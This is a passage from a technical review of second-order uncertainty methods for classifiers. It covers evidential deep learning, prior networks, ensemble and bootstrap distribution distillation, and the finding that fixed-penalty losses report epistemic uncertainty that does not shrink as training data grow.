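The critics read the table as support for the theorems, since the entropy is zero for very small λ and well above zero for large λ, even with very large samples. But the entropies in the lower three rows fall steadily as the number of tosses grows, which cannot happen under the loss in the theorems. If the penalty applied to every toss, the entropy for λ = 0.1 would level off near 9.7 bits.

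The pattern along the diagonals explains the discrepancy. The value 6.53 appears for λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and again for λ = 10 with 10,000 tosses, and 4.87 and 8.19 repeat in the same way, so the entropy depends almost entirely on the ratio λ/N. It also matches the entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation √(λ/2N), which for a ratio of 0.001 is 0.022 and gives 6.53 bits. That distribution minimises the loss when the penalty counts once for the whole dataset. The paper stresses that the penalty applies to each training example, so the simulation appears to have used a different loss from the one the paper analyses.

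The loss in the simulation behaves much better than the one in the theorems. The spread of the distribution it produces shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as a standard error does, and with λ = 0.5 it equals the standard error of the observed frequency of heads for a fair coin. The lower three rows are consistent with both requirements. The row of zeros doesn't fit, because λ = 0.00001 with 10 tosses has the same ratio λ/N as λ = 0.1 with 100,000 tosses, where the entropy is 1.58. The most likely cause is that the numerical optimiser failed to find such a narrow distribution.

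The simulation does support one of Bengs and colleagues' complaints, that λ and the sample size determine the spread almost regardless of which coin produced the tosses. When they repeated the simulation for a coin with 5% heads, they obtained nearly the same entropies, for instance 4.85 against 4.87 with λ = 0.1 and 1,000 tosses. Bayes' rule would give the biased coin a clearly narrower distribution, because its observed frequency varies less from sample to sample.

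### Could some other loss work?

The 2022 theorems cover the losses in use at the time. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any loss on labels could do better. They suppose that the learner has a belief Q about the true class distribution and reports a distribution Q̂, which may differ from its belief. If the belief is right, the expected loss of the report is

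S₂(Q̂, Q) = E_{π∼Q} E_{y∼π}[ L₂(Q̂, y) ]

By analogy with ordinary scoring rules, L₂ is proper if reporting Q̂ = Q is always at least as good as any other report, and strictly proper if it is always strictly better. With a strictly proper L₂, reporting epistemic uncertainty accurately would be the only optimal choice.

The definition itself rules this out. The inner expectation is linear in π, so averaging over Q leaves only the mean class distribution π̄ of the belief:

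S₂(Q̂, Q) = Σₖ π̄ₖ L₂(Q̂, k)

The beliefs Dir(1, 1) and Dir(51, 51) both have the mean (½, ½), so every report has the same expected loss under either belief. No loss can therefore make Dir(1, 1) the uniquely best report for the first belief and Dir(51, 51) the uniquely best report for the second. By the same reasoning, a loss that is proper but not strictly proper must give equal expected loss to all honest reports with the same mean. Such a loss can favor correct class probabilities, but it cannot favor a flat distribution over a sharp one with the same mean.

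Bengs and colleagues also make the stronger claim that large families of losses are not even proper. One family consists of continuous losses that are lower whenever the mean probability of the observed class is higher. With two classes, the Brier score of the mean prediction is a counterexample, because it belongs to this family but is proper, since it ignores the spread of Q. The proof needs a belief whose mean probability m for one class is below a certain bound, but for this loss the bound is m/2, so no such belief exists. The claim is correct if "proper" is replaced with "strictly proper".

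The other class consists of losses that sometimes score a flatter prediction better than one with a higher mean probability for the observed label, such as losses with a penalty that pulls towards the uniform distribution. The proof holds for two classes. Such a loss rewards a particular degree of sharpness whatever the learner believes. Bengs and colleagues say they have not completely ruled out a suitable loss, but the formula above does rule one out among strictly proper losses.

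The *Mirage* paper objects that the 2023 result has limited reach, because most methods minimise a KL divergence to a target distribution and do not average over labels drawn from π. The objection is right for methods that learn from an ensemble, because their training data contain class distributions and the loss compares Q with those. Meteorologists had studied second-order scores of this kind by 1971. But the objection is wrong for prior networks and evidence methods. Their target depends only on the label, so the KL divergence to it is a loss of the form L₂(Q, y), and the 2023 result applies.

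### Two labels for the same input

The argument so far assumes one label per input, and a second independent label for the same input changes what we can learn from the data. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) considers pairs of labels for a two-class problem. Suppose a classifier outputs 50% for every image in two groups. In the first group, each image has a 50% chance of being labeled positive. In the second, half of the images are certainly positive and half are certainly negative, but the classifier does not separate them. With one label per image, both groups have half positive and half negative labels. With two labels per image, the labels agree half the time in the first group and always in the second.

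The variance of the true class probabilities within a group equals the fraction of inputs whose two labels are both positive, minus the square of the overall positive rate. This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the first group and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the second. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* requires a classifier to output this variance alongside its mean prediction, and defines it as calibrated when both match the data. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) generalises this to k labels per input. It either treats each set of k labels as one label in a larger classification problem or uses a calibration set to correct an existing classifier after training.

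Hüllermeier (2022) explains in a conference talk, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, that calibration can correct class probabilities because it pools inputs with the same score, and that similar treatment is possible in principle at the second-order level. The critics are right that the true class distribution at a single input is one fixed vector. But the true class distributions vary across the inputs that a classifier fails to distinguish, and this variation is a ground truth that pairs of labels can recover.

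This approach requires a second annotator to label each image independently. It also measures a different quantity from the one Bengs and colleagues ask for. The variance reflects what the classifier misses about the inputs in a group, so collecting more pairs makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the variance, which falls only when the classifier learns to tell the inputs apart.

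## The ensemble view: taking the distribution from many models

The critics' objection to learning a Dirichlet from labels no longer applies if the training data contain class distributions. An ensemble can supply them, and a single network can learn to output a Dirichlet that fits the members' predictions. In this view, a Dirichlet network is a compressed copy of the ensemble, and the disagreement it represents already exists in the members' predictions.

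*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* reaches this position through criticism of evidential methods. It attributes their problem to using a single trained set of weights, which leaves the Dirichlet's width with nothing to estimate. It proposes bringing back a random training procedure, meaning any procedure that produces a somewhat different classifier each time it runs on the same dataset. Repeated runs define a distribution over predictions at every input, and the Dirichlet network learns to reproduce that distribution.

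The remedy depends on the classifiers behaving in a certain way as the dataset grows: they must come to agree on familiar inputs but keep disagreeing on unfamiliar ones. The paper assumes this without proving it.

### Ensemble distribution distillation

Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another network or an ensemble. The usual student learns only the ensemble's average prediction. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020) note in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* that this loses the distinction between data uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty. For example, two models that output 60/40 and 40/60 have the same average as two that output 90/10 and 10/90, although the second pair disagrees more.

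Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, train the student on the whole set of predictions:

1. Train M classifiers on the same labelled data from different random starting weights. They used M = 100.
2. Run all M classifiers on every training image and store the class distributions π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ᴹ⁾. The labels play no further part.
3. Train one network, whose exponentiated logits are the Dirichlet parameters α(x), to make the stored distributions as probable as possible:

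L = −(1/M) Σₘ ln Dir(π⁽ᵐ⁾ | α(x))

Apart from a constant, this loss is the forward KL divergence from the ensemble's points to the student's Dirichlet. It avoids the conflicting targets of prior networks because, for inputs where classes overlap, every member should predict a point near the middle of the simplex.

If two models predict 60/40 and 40/60, the best-fitting Dirichlet is about Dir(12.5, 12.5). If they predict 90/10 and 10/90, it is about Dir(0.65, 0.65). Both distributions have the same mean, but the precision falls from 25 to 1.3 only because the models disagree more.

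The loss is hard to minimise at first. On training images almost every member puts nearly all the probability on the correct class, so their points crowd into one corner, while an untrained student has most of its density near the centre. Malinin and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both the ensemble and the student by a temperature of 10, which moves the two distributions closer together, and later lower the temperature to 1. Starting temperatures below 5 did not work well. They also mix a tiny amount of the uniform distribution into the ensemble's predictions, because the loss contains ln π and would become infinite if the computer rounded a probability to zero.

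These are the classification errors, in percent, for networks of the VGG-16 type:

| Dataset | One network | Ensemble of 100 | Student of the average | Student of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 |

The student trained on the ensemble's distribution keeps part of the ensemble's advantage, including in calibration. On CIFAR-100, calibration error was 9.3% for a single network, 4.9% for this student and 1.2% for the ensemble.

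The ensemble's behaviour was harder to copy away from the training data. On a toy problem with three spiral-shaped classes, the student matched the ensemble near the training points but had patches of low epistemic uncertainty far from them. It had been trained on the ensemble's predictions only for training inputs, where the members disagree less than they do on new inputs. When Malinin and colleagues also trained the student on the ensemble's predictions for a ring of distant points, the patches disappeared.

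For images, they added photographs from another dataset in the same way. A prior network is trained toward the same flat target for every extra image, whereas in distillation the ensemble sets the target for each one, so nobody has to decide which images are unfamiliar. The difference shows in calibration. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the extra data for CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 37.9% for a prior network and 5.6% for the distilled network. Malinin and colleagues concede that these photographs were a poor choice for the prior network.

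### Proxy targets for many classes

Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get the likelihood loss to begin converging on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They explain the failure by the gradient with respect to the logit of class k:

∂L/∂zₖ = αₖ · [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σₘ ln πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾]

The last term is the logarithm of a probability, which is large in size when the probability is tiny. Suppose the student starts from a flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes, and the ensemble gives the correct class 0.9999 and divides the rest equally. The gradients then have these sizes:

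| Loss | Correct class | Each of the 999 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Dirichlet likelihood | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Reverse KL to a proxy Dirichlet | 164,000 | 101 |

Under the likelihood loss, the 999 wrong classes together contribute over a thousand times as much as the correct one. As a result, training mostly fits the student to tiny differences in the probabilities the ensemble gives irrelevant classes, such as one in ten million versus one in twenty million.

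The remedy replaces the stored points with a proxy, a Dirichlet that the designer computes from them before training the student. Its mean is the ensemble's average prediction π̂. Its precision comes from an approximation that the statistician Thomas Minka published in 2000:

β̃₀ = (K − 1) / (2 Σₖ π̂ₖ [ln π̂ₖ − (1/M) Σₘ ln πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾]), with βₖ = π̂ₖβ̃₀ + 1

The sum in the denominator is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's mean to its members, so more disagreement lowers the precision. Ryabinin and colleagues add 1 to every parameter to make training more stable. For the pair 60/40 and 40/60, the proxy is Dir(13.2, 13.2), close to the maximum-likelihood fit. For 90/10 and 10/90, the proxy is Dir(1.5, 1.5), while the maximum-likelihood fit is Dir(0.65, 0.65), so with few classes, adding 1 hides the sharpest disagreements.

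The student then minimises the reverse KL divergence to the proxy. The last row of the gradient table applies this loss to a proxy with a precision of 100,000, without the added 1s, and the correct class now dominates. Forward KL to the same proxy would bring back the imbalance. Malinin and Gales gave a different reason for reversing the divergence in 2019, but here each input has a single target, so there are no conflicting labels to average.

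On ImageNet, a single ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy and an ensemble of ten reached 79.0%. A student trained on the distribution of the ensemble's predictions reached 77.1%, and one trained only on their average reached 77.0%. On artificially corrupted images, the student trained on the distribution had a calibration error of 4.5%, the same as the ensemble, compared with 5.9% for the student trained on the average. Training on the distribution also converged on English–German translation, where the network chooses among 40,000 word pieces.

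On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs for testing OOD detection, the ensemble's disagreement gave an AUROC of 62.7% and the proxies computed directly from the ensemble gave 62.9%, but the student reached only 53.2%. Replacing the ensemble's points with a Dirichlet did not reduce detection performance there, but the student did not learn to produce the right Dirichlet for images it had never seen. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) still describes both the likelihood and proxy versions as established forms of distribution distillation.

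### Dropout noise and resampled data

Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, do without a separate ensemble. Their network passes its final features through the last layer by two routes. The teacher route multiplies the features by several samples of random Gaussian noise to produce several class distributions, which cross-entropy trains on the label. The student route has no noise, and its exponentiated logits are the parameters of a Dirichlet. Training fits a proxy Dirichlet to the teacher's temperature-softened predictions and pulls the student's Dirichlet towards it. Only the student route is kept after training, so the final network has ordinary size and speed. The method adds a few passes through the last layer during training.

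In this method, the spread comes from the noise, whose strength the designer chooses. The network can learn features that are more or less sensitive to the noise. But epistemic uncertainty should depend on the number of training images, and nothing ties the noise to that number.

The *Mirage* paper proposes varying the data instead, through a method it calls bootstrap distillation. It draws 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training set, trains a classifier on each, and distils the 100 classifiers with the likelihood loss and a falling temperature. Random starting weights and dropout capture variation from optimisation and architecture, whereas resampling also tests how consistent the training data are with one another. This follows Jürgens and colleagues (2024), who define the ideal second-order distribution as the spread of predictions a learner would produce if it trained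 on fresh datasets of the same size from the same source.

The model of the coin in the critics' argument has one parameter, and its cross-entropy loss has one minimum. A hundred such models with different starting values all end at 0.7, whether the data are 7 heads in 10 tosses or 7 million in 10 million. An ensemble that varies only the starting value therefore gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero at any sample size. If the models are instead trained on different subsets of the tosses, their estimates differ noticeably with 10 tosses and hardly at all with 10 million.

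The size of the subsets affects the spread, though. A standard bootstrap draws as many examples as the dataset contains, with replacement. For 1,000 coin tosses with 70% heads, it gives a spread of 0.0145, which is the usual standard error. Subsets of 80% drawn without replacement share most of their tosses and give half that spread, 0.007. A neural network's predictions may not follow the same rule, but the example suggests that the distilled spread needs rescaling before it is read as sampling error.

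### Dirichlets fitted to many predictions without a student

Two papers from 2026 fit a Dirichlet to many predictions and skip the copying. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, train up to 50 networks with cross-entropy and match the Dirichlet to the mean μₖ and variance σₖ² of their probabilities for each class:

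α₀ = μₖ(1 − μₖ)/σₖ² − 1

They averaged this precision over the classes and multiplied it by the means to get the parameters. They then tested whether maximum likelihood improves the fit. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy with five or ten networks but not with more, and it made the predictions underconfident. A plausible cause is that the likelihood is sensitive to tiny probabilities.

Their main test uses DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with seven classes. The classifier declines to answer when the total variance of the Dirichlet exceeds a threshold, which they set on separate images so that about 10% of the answers are wrong. These are the results on 1,002 test images, in percent, with two evidential networks for comparison:

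| Method | Accuracy on all images | Images answered | Accuracy on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet fitted to 50 networks | 79.7 | 70 | 89.9 |
| Evidential, digamma loss | 76.0 | 63 | 91.3 |
| Evidential, exponential evidence | 75.1 | 56 | 91.4 |

Using the fitted Dirichlet, the ensemble answers more questions than the single network at a similar accuracy, but it has 50 networks and was already more accurate on the full set. The result is mostly evidence for using an ensemble, because the Dirichlet itself adds little. Its variance for class k is μₖ(1 − μₖ)/(α₀ + 1), which equals the ensemble variance σₖ² when α₀ is estimated from that class alone.

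Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, apply the same formula to 100 dropout passes through one network, using only the predicted class. Their score is K/α₀, which evidential deep learning calls vacuity. The score rose sharply for data from a different source but barely changed when noise made the predictions much less accurate. On MNIST, its median was 0.33 for test digits and 19.19 for images of clothing. Heavy noise on the digits cut accuracy from 99% to 10%, the level of guessing, but raised the median only to 0.53. On a table of Titanic passengers, noise cut accuracy from 78% to 63% and raised the median from 0.026 to 0.028.

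### The cost and the arbitrariness of the ensemble

Distillation saves computation only at test time, because it still requires training the ensemble. Malinin and colleagues found that 20 networks gave a better student than 5, with no clear gain beyond 20. The *Mirage* paper found that bootstrap distillation kept improving with more networks, up to the maximum tested of 100, particularly on CIFAR-100. The ensemble-fitted Dirichlets of Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki save no computation even at test time, since every network has to run on every new input.

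A more basic objection is that a model trained to copy an ensemble also copies whatever is arbitrary about it. The engineer's choices of architecture, number of members, source of randomness and length of training all change how much the members disagree. Fathullah and Gales warn that large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and are all overconfident, which leaves little disagreement for the copy to learn. In Malinin's thesis, the ensemble's members agreed again far from their training data, so a perfect copy would be confident there too.

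Results in the appendix of *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* show that the architecture can change which uncertainty score works better. Ensembles trained on CIFAR-100 were tested on detecting images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. With VGG-16 networks, mutual information reached an AUROC of 88.4% and total entropy 82.4%. With Wide ResNets, which classify better, mutual information reached 78.8% and total entropy 82.7%. Students distilled from these ensembles would have shown the same reversal.

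The objection is correct, but a distilled model can be checked against its source, unlike a hand-set target such as a precision of 100. An engineer can run the ensemble on new images and measure how much the student differs from it, as Ryabinin and colleagues did on ImageNet-O. Bootstrap distillation has a further advantage because part of its spread estimates how much the predictions would change with a different sample of data, a quantity that statisticians can define without reference to any network.

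## Does the reported uncertainty fall as data accumulate?

More training data should bring the predictions of an ensemble's members closer together, and a network distilled from them should then report less epistemic uncertainty. Prior networks and the evidence methods have no ensemble to copy, so they learn from labels and a sharpness that the designer chose. In a coin-toss example from critics of these methods, one of their losses gave the same spread after ten tosses as after 100,000. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues prove that most of these methods behave this way, and they check the result on images.

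### One optimum for three methods

Reverse-KL prior networks, Belief Matching and Posterior Networks came from different ideas, but their losses on familiar inputs differ only by constants. Start with a prior p(π) over class distributions, usually the flat Dirichlet. For a label y, apply Bayes' rule, but count the label ν times:

p_ν(π | y) ∝ p(π) · (π_y)^ν

If the prior is Dir(β), this update adds ν to the labelled class's parameter. With a flat prior and ν = s, the result is the sharp target of a reverse-KL prior network. The divergence from the network's output q to this target is

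KL(q ‖ p_ν(· | y)) = ν · E_q[−ln π_y] + KL(q ‖ p) + constant

Dividing the right-hand side by ν and setting λ = 1/ν gives the Belief Matching loss, which is also the Posterior Network loss when the prior is flat.

Averaging over the labels at x gives a divergence to a single distribution, as it did for reverse-KL prior networks:

Σ_c P(c | x) · KL(q ‖ p_ν(· | c)) = KL(q ‖ p*) + constant, with p*(π | x) ∝ p(π) · exp(ν Σ_c P(c | x) ln π_c)

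With a Dirichlet prior, this is

p* = Dir(β + ν · P(· | x))

This formula does not include the number of training examples. The data determine the class probabilities P(· | x), and the designer chooses ν.

Shen and colleagues prove the result for any prior and any likelihood, so it covers a squared-error loss. For that loss, the optimum is a normal density around the true class probabilities, cut off at the edges of the simplex, with a width that depends only on λ. However, they apply the KL penalty to the whole Dirichlet, whereas the original loss of evidential deep learning exempts the labelled class, so the evidence for a clear-cut input can grow without limit. The theorem also doesn't cover forward-KL prior networks. In both of these cases, the optimum still doesn't depend on the number of examples.

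The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) derive the corresponding result for a finite training set in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. A network that fits its training set perfectly adds exactly ν to the Dirichlet parameter for each input's label, so its vacuity, K divided by the precision, is K/(K + ν) at every training input. With ten classes and ν = 100, the vacuity is 0.09 whether the network was trained on a thousand images or a million.

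The count never grows as data accumulate because, in the statistical model behind these losses, every image has its own unknown class distribution and supplies only one label from it. This is like tossing a thousand different coins once each instead of tossing one coin a thousand times. The network shares information between similar images by giving them similar outputs, but this improves only the class probabilities.

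### How far a fixed target is from Bayes' rule

Suppose that half of a coin's N tosses land heads. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives Dir(1 + N/2, 1 + N/2), and the standard deviation of the probability of heads is 1/(2√(N + 3)). The fixed target gives the same expression with ν in place of N:

| Tosses | Bayes' rule | Fixed target, ν = 100 | Fixed target, ν = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
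| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

The last column shows results for λ = 10⁻⁴, the default in Shen and colleagues' experiments. After ten tosses, its standard deviation is about 28 times too small.

At such settings the uncertainty is nearly zero from the start, although critics usually complain that it never vanishes. For a clear-cut input with ten classes and λ = 10⁻⁴, the target's mutual information is 0.0004 nats, compared with 0.37 for the flat Dirichlet. The more serious fault seems to me to be that the network has the same near-certain target whether it is trained on a few hundred images or 50,000.

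The fixed target also distorts data uncertainty, which should be a property of the coin alone. These are the expected entropies, in nats, under the fixed target:

| λ | Fair coin (true value 0.693) | Coin that always lands heads (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.553 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.653 | 0.252 |
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.051 |

With λ = 1, the two coins look almost equally noisy. This distortion shrinks as λ falls, so it is a weaker objection than the sample-size one. But engineers still set λ separately for each dataset. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, trains evidential networks with a final penalty weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet.

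### What happened on real images

Shen and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data and measured their accuracy and average mutual information on test data. Accuracy rose with the size of the training set, while mutual information stayed almost constant. The same happened on a toy problem with three Gaussian clusters. The uncertainty of their bootstrap-distilled network, which learns from classifiers trained on different subsets of the data, fell steadily as the training set grew.

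The theorem describes only the optimum, so a network trained on few images could in principle still assign little evidence to test images, and its uncertainty would then fall as the training set grew. The flat curves show that this did not happen, at least on average.

A second experiment varied λ from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the networks detected four kinds of OOD images. Smaller values always gave better detection. Tuning λ for detection therefore leads to the sharpest target, which is also the most overconfident one for a small dataset.

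### Precision as an energy score

Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are OOD detectors of a known type. An energy-based detector computes the free energy of a classifier's logits,

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and flags inputs whose energy is high. If the Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = exp(zₖ), the sum is the precision, so the energy is simply −ln α₀. One published detector adds two penalties to cross-entropy, which push the energy of familiar inputs below one margin and the energy of OOD inputs above another. A reverse-KL prior network does nearly the same thing. With ten classes and ν = 10,000, its targets put the two margins at about −9.2 and −2.3.

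One experiment tested whether the Dirichlet contributes anything further by replacing the KL divergence with a plain squared error between ln α and the logarithm of the target's parameters. This loss does not involve a distribution on the simplex. The model still detected OOD and ambiguous images about as well as before.

The two losses are not equivalent, because the squared error averages logarithms. With ν = 100, an input whose labels are split evenly between two classes gets Dir(10, 10) from the squared error and Dir(51, 51) from reverse KL. This difference mattered little in practice, which supports the energy reading and suggests that the precision works as a score for how familiar an input looks. Such a score can rank inputs correctly without being a number of observations.

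### A reference distribution from resampled training sets

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) ask how much uncertainty a model should report. Their benchmark, which bootstrap distillation also follows, is the spread of an ordinary classifier's predictions at x when it is trained separately on many fresh datasets of size N. They call this the reference distribution at x. For a fair coin, it is the spread of the observed frequency of heads, which has a standard deviation of 0.050 for 100 tosses and 0.016 for 1,000.

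The reference depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much predictions vary, not how far they are from the truth, so classifiers that all extrapolate in the same wrong way would produce a narrow reference.

Their test uses one input x and two classes. The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the first class is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The labels are very noisy, which makes this probability hard to estimate. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and estimated the reference for each size from 100 resampled training sets. They compared it with the Beta distributions, the two-class case of the Dirichlet, that second-order networks of the same architecture produced.

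The study used two kinds of loss. The outer loss is averaged over class distributions drawn from the model's output, as in the evidence methods, while the inner loss is computed on the average prediction, as in ordinary cross-entropy.

Without a penalty, the outer loss gave a distribution close to a single point at every sample size. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues measured this difference using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance remained relatively large for every λ from 0 to 0.5, both inside and outside the training range.

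The inner loss does not depend on the precision, so many Beta distributions fit equally well, and repeated runs on the same 1,000 examples ended with very different parameters. Adding a penalty reduces this variation, but the result is the flattest of the distributions that fit. For a fair coin, the flat Dir(1, 1) has the right mean and incurs no penalty, so it is the optimum for any positive penalty weight λ after any number of tosses.

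Jürgens and colleagues rewrite the penalised problem as a constrained one. Minimising the fit term plus λ times the penalty is the same as minimising the fit term while holding the penalty, summed over all training inputs, to a fixed level, which they call an "uncertainty budget". Strictly, the constraint sets a lower bound on total entropy, because the penalty punishes low entropy. The outer loss always pushes entropy down, so the total settles at that bound, and λ determines how high the bound is.

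Their theorem on penalised losses is weak on its own, since it shows only that for any data source, some λ and some input give a mismatch with the reference. It becomes stronger when combined with the fixed-target theorem. A constant λ gives every familiar input the same precision, but the reference is wide where data are sparse and narrow where they are dense, so no single λ can match it everywhere. They concede that OOD detection and similar tasks need only a correct ranking of inputs, which probably explains why the methods do well on them.

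### Keeping the score and changing the claim

Recent defenders mostly accept the theorem and claim less for the method. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) adopt Meinert and colleagues' argument that evidential learning is a "useful heuristic" and not an exact measurement. The click model predicts clicks on search results by multiplying the probability that the user looks at a position by the probability that the item there is attractive, with a Beta distribution for each factor.

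They show that their own loss has the defect the critics describe. It averages the likelihood of the click log over the Beta distributions, and an average cannot exceed the maximum, so the best distributions shrink to points at the most likely values. The usual remedy is to reward entropy, but then the designer must again choose a weight.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, also accept that the reported uncertainty does not reach zero with unlimited data. They reply that it is distributional uncertainty, and reserve the word "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. In their account, the network performs a generalised Bayesian update, in which a temperature τ = 1/λ controls how much each label counts. They show that for a large precision α₀

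I[y, π] ≈ (K − 1) / (2α₀)

so mutual information shrinks in proportion to vacuity. As they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, vacuity, mutual information and variance rose together, while the disagreement of an ensemble followed a different trend.

The agreement among the first three measures is weak evidence, because all are computed from the same Dirichlet and would agree even if its precision were meaningless. The ensemble's different curve is more informative, but it fits the critics' and defenders' views equally well.

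Calling this quantity distributional rather than epistemic uncertainty has some justification. Malinin and Gales meant distributional uncertainty to identify inputs unlike the training data, so it should be low for a familiar input whatever the size of the training set. But the network then gives no estimate of the uncertainty due to a small training set, which is one of the two things epistemic uncertainty was supposed to cover.

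### Plug-in losses and the softmax classifier

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method by replacing the expected loss with the loss at the Dirichlet's mean. The difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/α₀ for smooth losses, and also for cross-entropy as long as the labelled class keeps some minimum probability. An ordinary softmax classifier is a special case, with αₖ = exp(zₖ) and cross-entropy at the mean as its loss.

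This result bears on sample size, although the simplification was not designed to address it. A plug-in loss depends only on the mean, so it does not directly constrain precision. If it approximates the expected loss well at high precision, then the expected loss barely changes with precision there either, and the KL term determines the precision.

Their experiment used recordings of 30 spoken command words. The classifier refuses to answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which they set so that 99.9% of the accepted answers are correct. The table gives the percentage of all test recordings that it then accepts and classifies correctly, averaged over five runs, with either entropy or vacuity as the uncertainty score:

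| Network | Entropy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax with KL penalty | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy with KL penalty | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy without penalty | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential, plug-in cross-entropy without penalty | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Removing the KL penalty from the evidential network lowered the vacuity result from 81.6% to 47.1%, and adding one to the softmax network raised it from 62.0% to 80.4%. The expected loss alone did not make vacuity useful. Differences of a few points mean little because the results varied a lot between runs.

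The plug-in network is an exception because its vacuity works without a penalty. This is probably because its Dirichlet parameters cannot fall below 1. To give a class a high probability, the network has to add evidence e for that class and keep the evidence for the others near zero. Its output is then roughly Dir(1 + e, 1, …, 1), so both entropy and vacuity depend only on e. That would explain why the two scores give identical results in this row and nearly identical ones for the penalised evidential network. In these networks, the second-order distribution adds almost no information beyond the class probabilities. Hayta and colleagues tested only one dataset and familiar kinds of input, so the result may not hold for OOD detection.

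### Replacing the constant with a local count

A more ambitious reply changes the method so that the uncertainty does fall. If ν acts as a number of observations, it should be the number of training examples near x, which is roughly the size n of the training set times the density of inputs at x. Carlotti and colleagues therefore use

Dir(β + n · p̂(x) · P̂(· | x))

where p̂ is an estimate of the input density and P̂ comes from a classifier. They train the two separately, and the classifier can be a random forest or anything else that outputs class probabilities. They prove that the distribution closes in on the true class probabilities as n grows, provided that both estimates converge to the truth.

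Posterior Networks aim to estimate the same quantity, since N_c · p(x | c) and n · p(x) · P(c | x) are equal by Bayes' rule. The new version also depends on the scale of x, as they do, so recording x in millimetres instead of centimetres divides every pseudo-count by ten.

The count also does not depend on the classifier, so a poor classifier and an excellent one trained on the same data would get the same pseudo-counts and the same epistemic uncertainty. The reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues would differ between them. So the uncertainty now falls with more data, but it is not guaranteed to have the right size. The repair also supports the critics' central point, because the sharpness now comes from a density estimate instead of a loss on labels.

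In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) drop the KL penalty, which removes the fixed target, and replace the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution. They report that the model's epistemic uncertainty decreases with more data.

Their loss does not explain the decrease. It is the expected squared error plus a term that does not involve the precision. The first critics' theorem covers such losses, so at any sample size the minimum is a distribution concentrated at a single point. Something else must keep the output distribution spread out, perhaps the limit they place on the size of the network's outputs or the point at which training stops. The decrease may well be real, but it could change with the architecture or the length of training.

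### A test that would settle it

For the constant-λ losses, the theorem and the flat curves agree, and I see little left to dispute about the size of the uncertainty. The heuristic defence depends on the uncertainty ranking inputs correctly, and that question remains open. The curves of Shen and colleagues average over a whole test set, and the Wasserstein distance mixes errors in the mean with errors in the spread, so neither measures the ranking.

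An experiment on real images could test whether the reported uncertainty falls as data accumulate. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can be divided into 50 separate sets of 1,000 or ten sets of 5,000. Training an ordinary classifier on each set would give a reference spread for every test image at both sample sizes, though ten classifiers estimate a standard deviation only to within about 25%. An evidential network could then be trained on one set of each size to check whether its spread falls as much as the reference spread does. The theorem predicts that it will not if λ is constant. The experiment could also check whether the network's spread ranks the test images in the same order as the reference.

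If the order matches, the score can stand in for epistemic uncertainty in tasks that need only a ranking, such as choosing which images to label next. Otherwise, the score measures something else, most likely how typical an image looks. Repeating the experiment with a weaker classifier would also test the density-based repair, because this would change the reference spread but not the local count.

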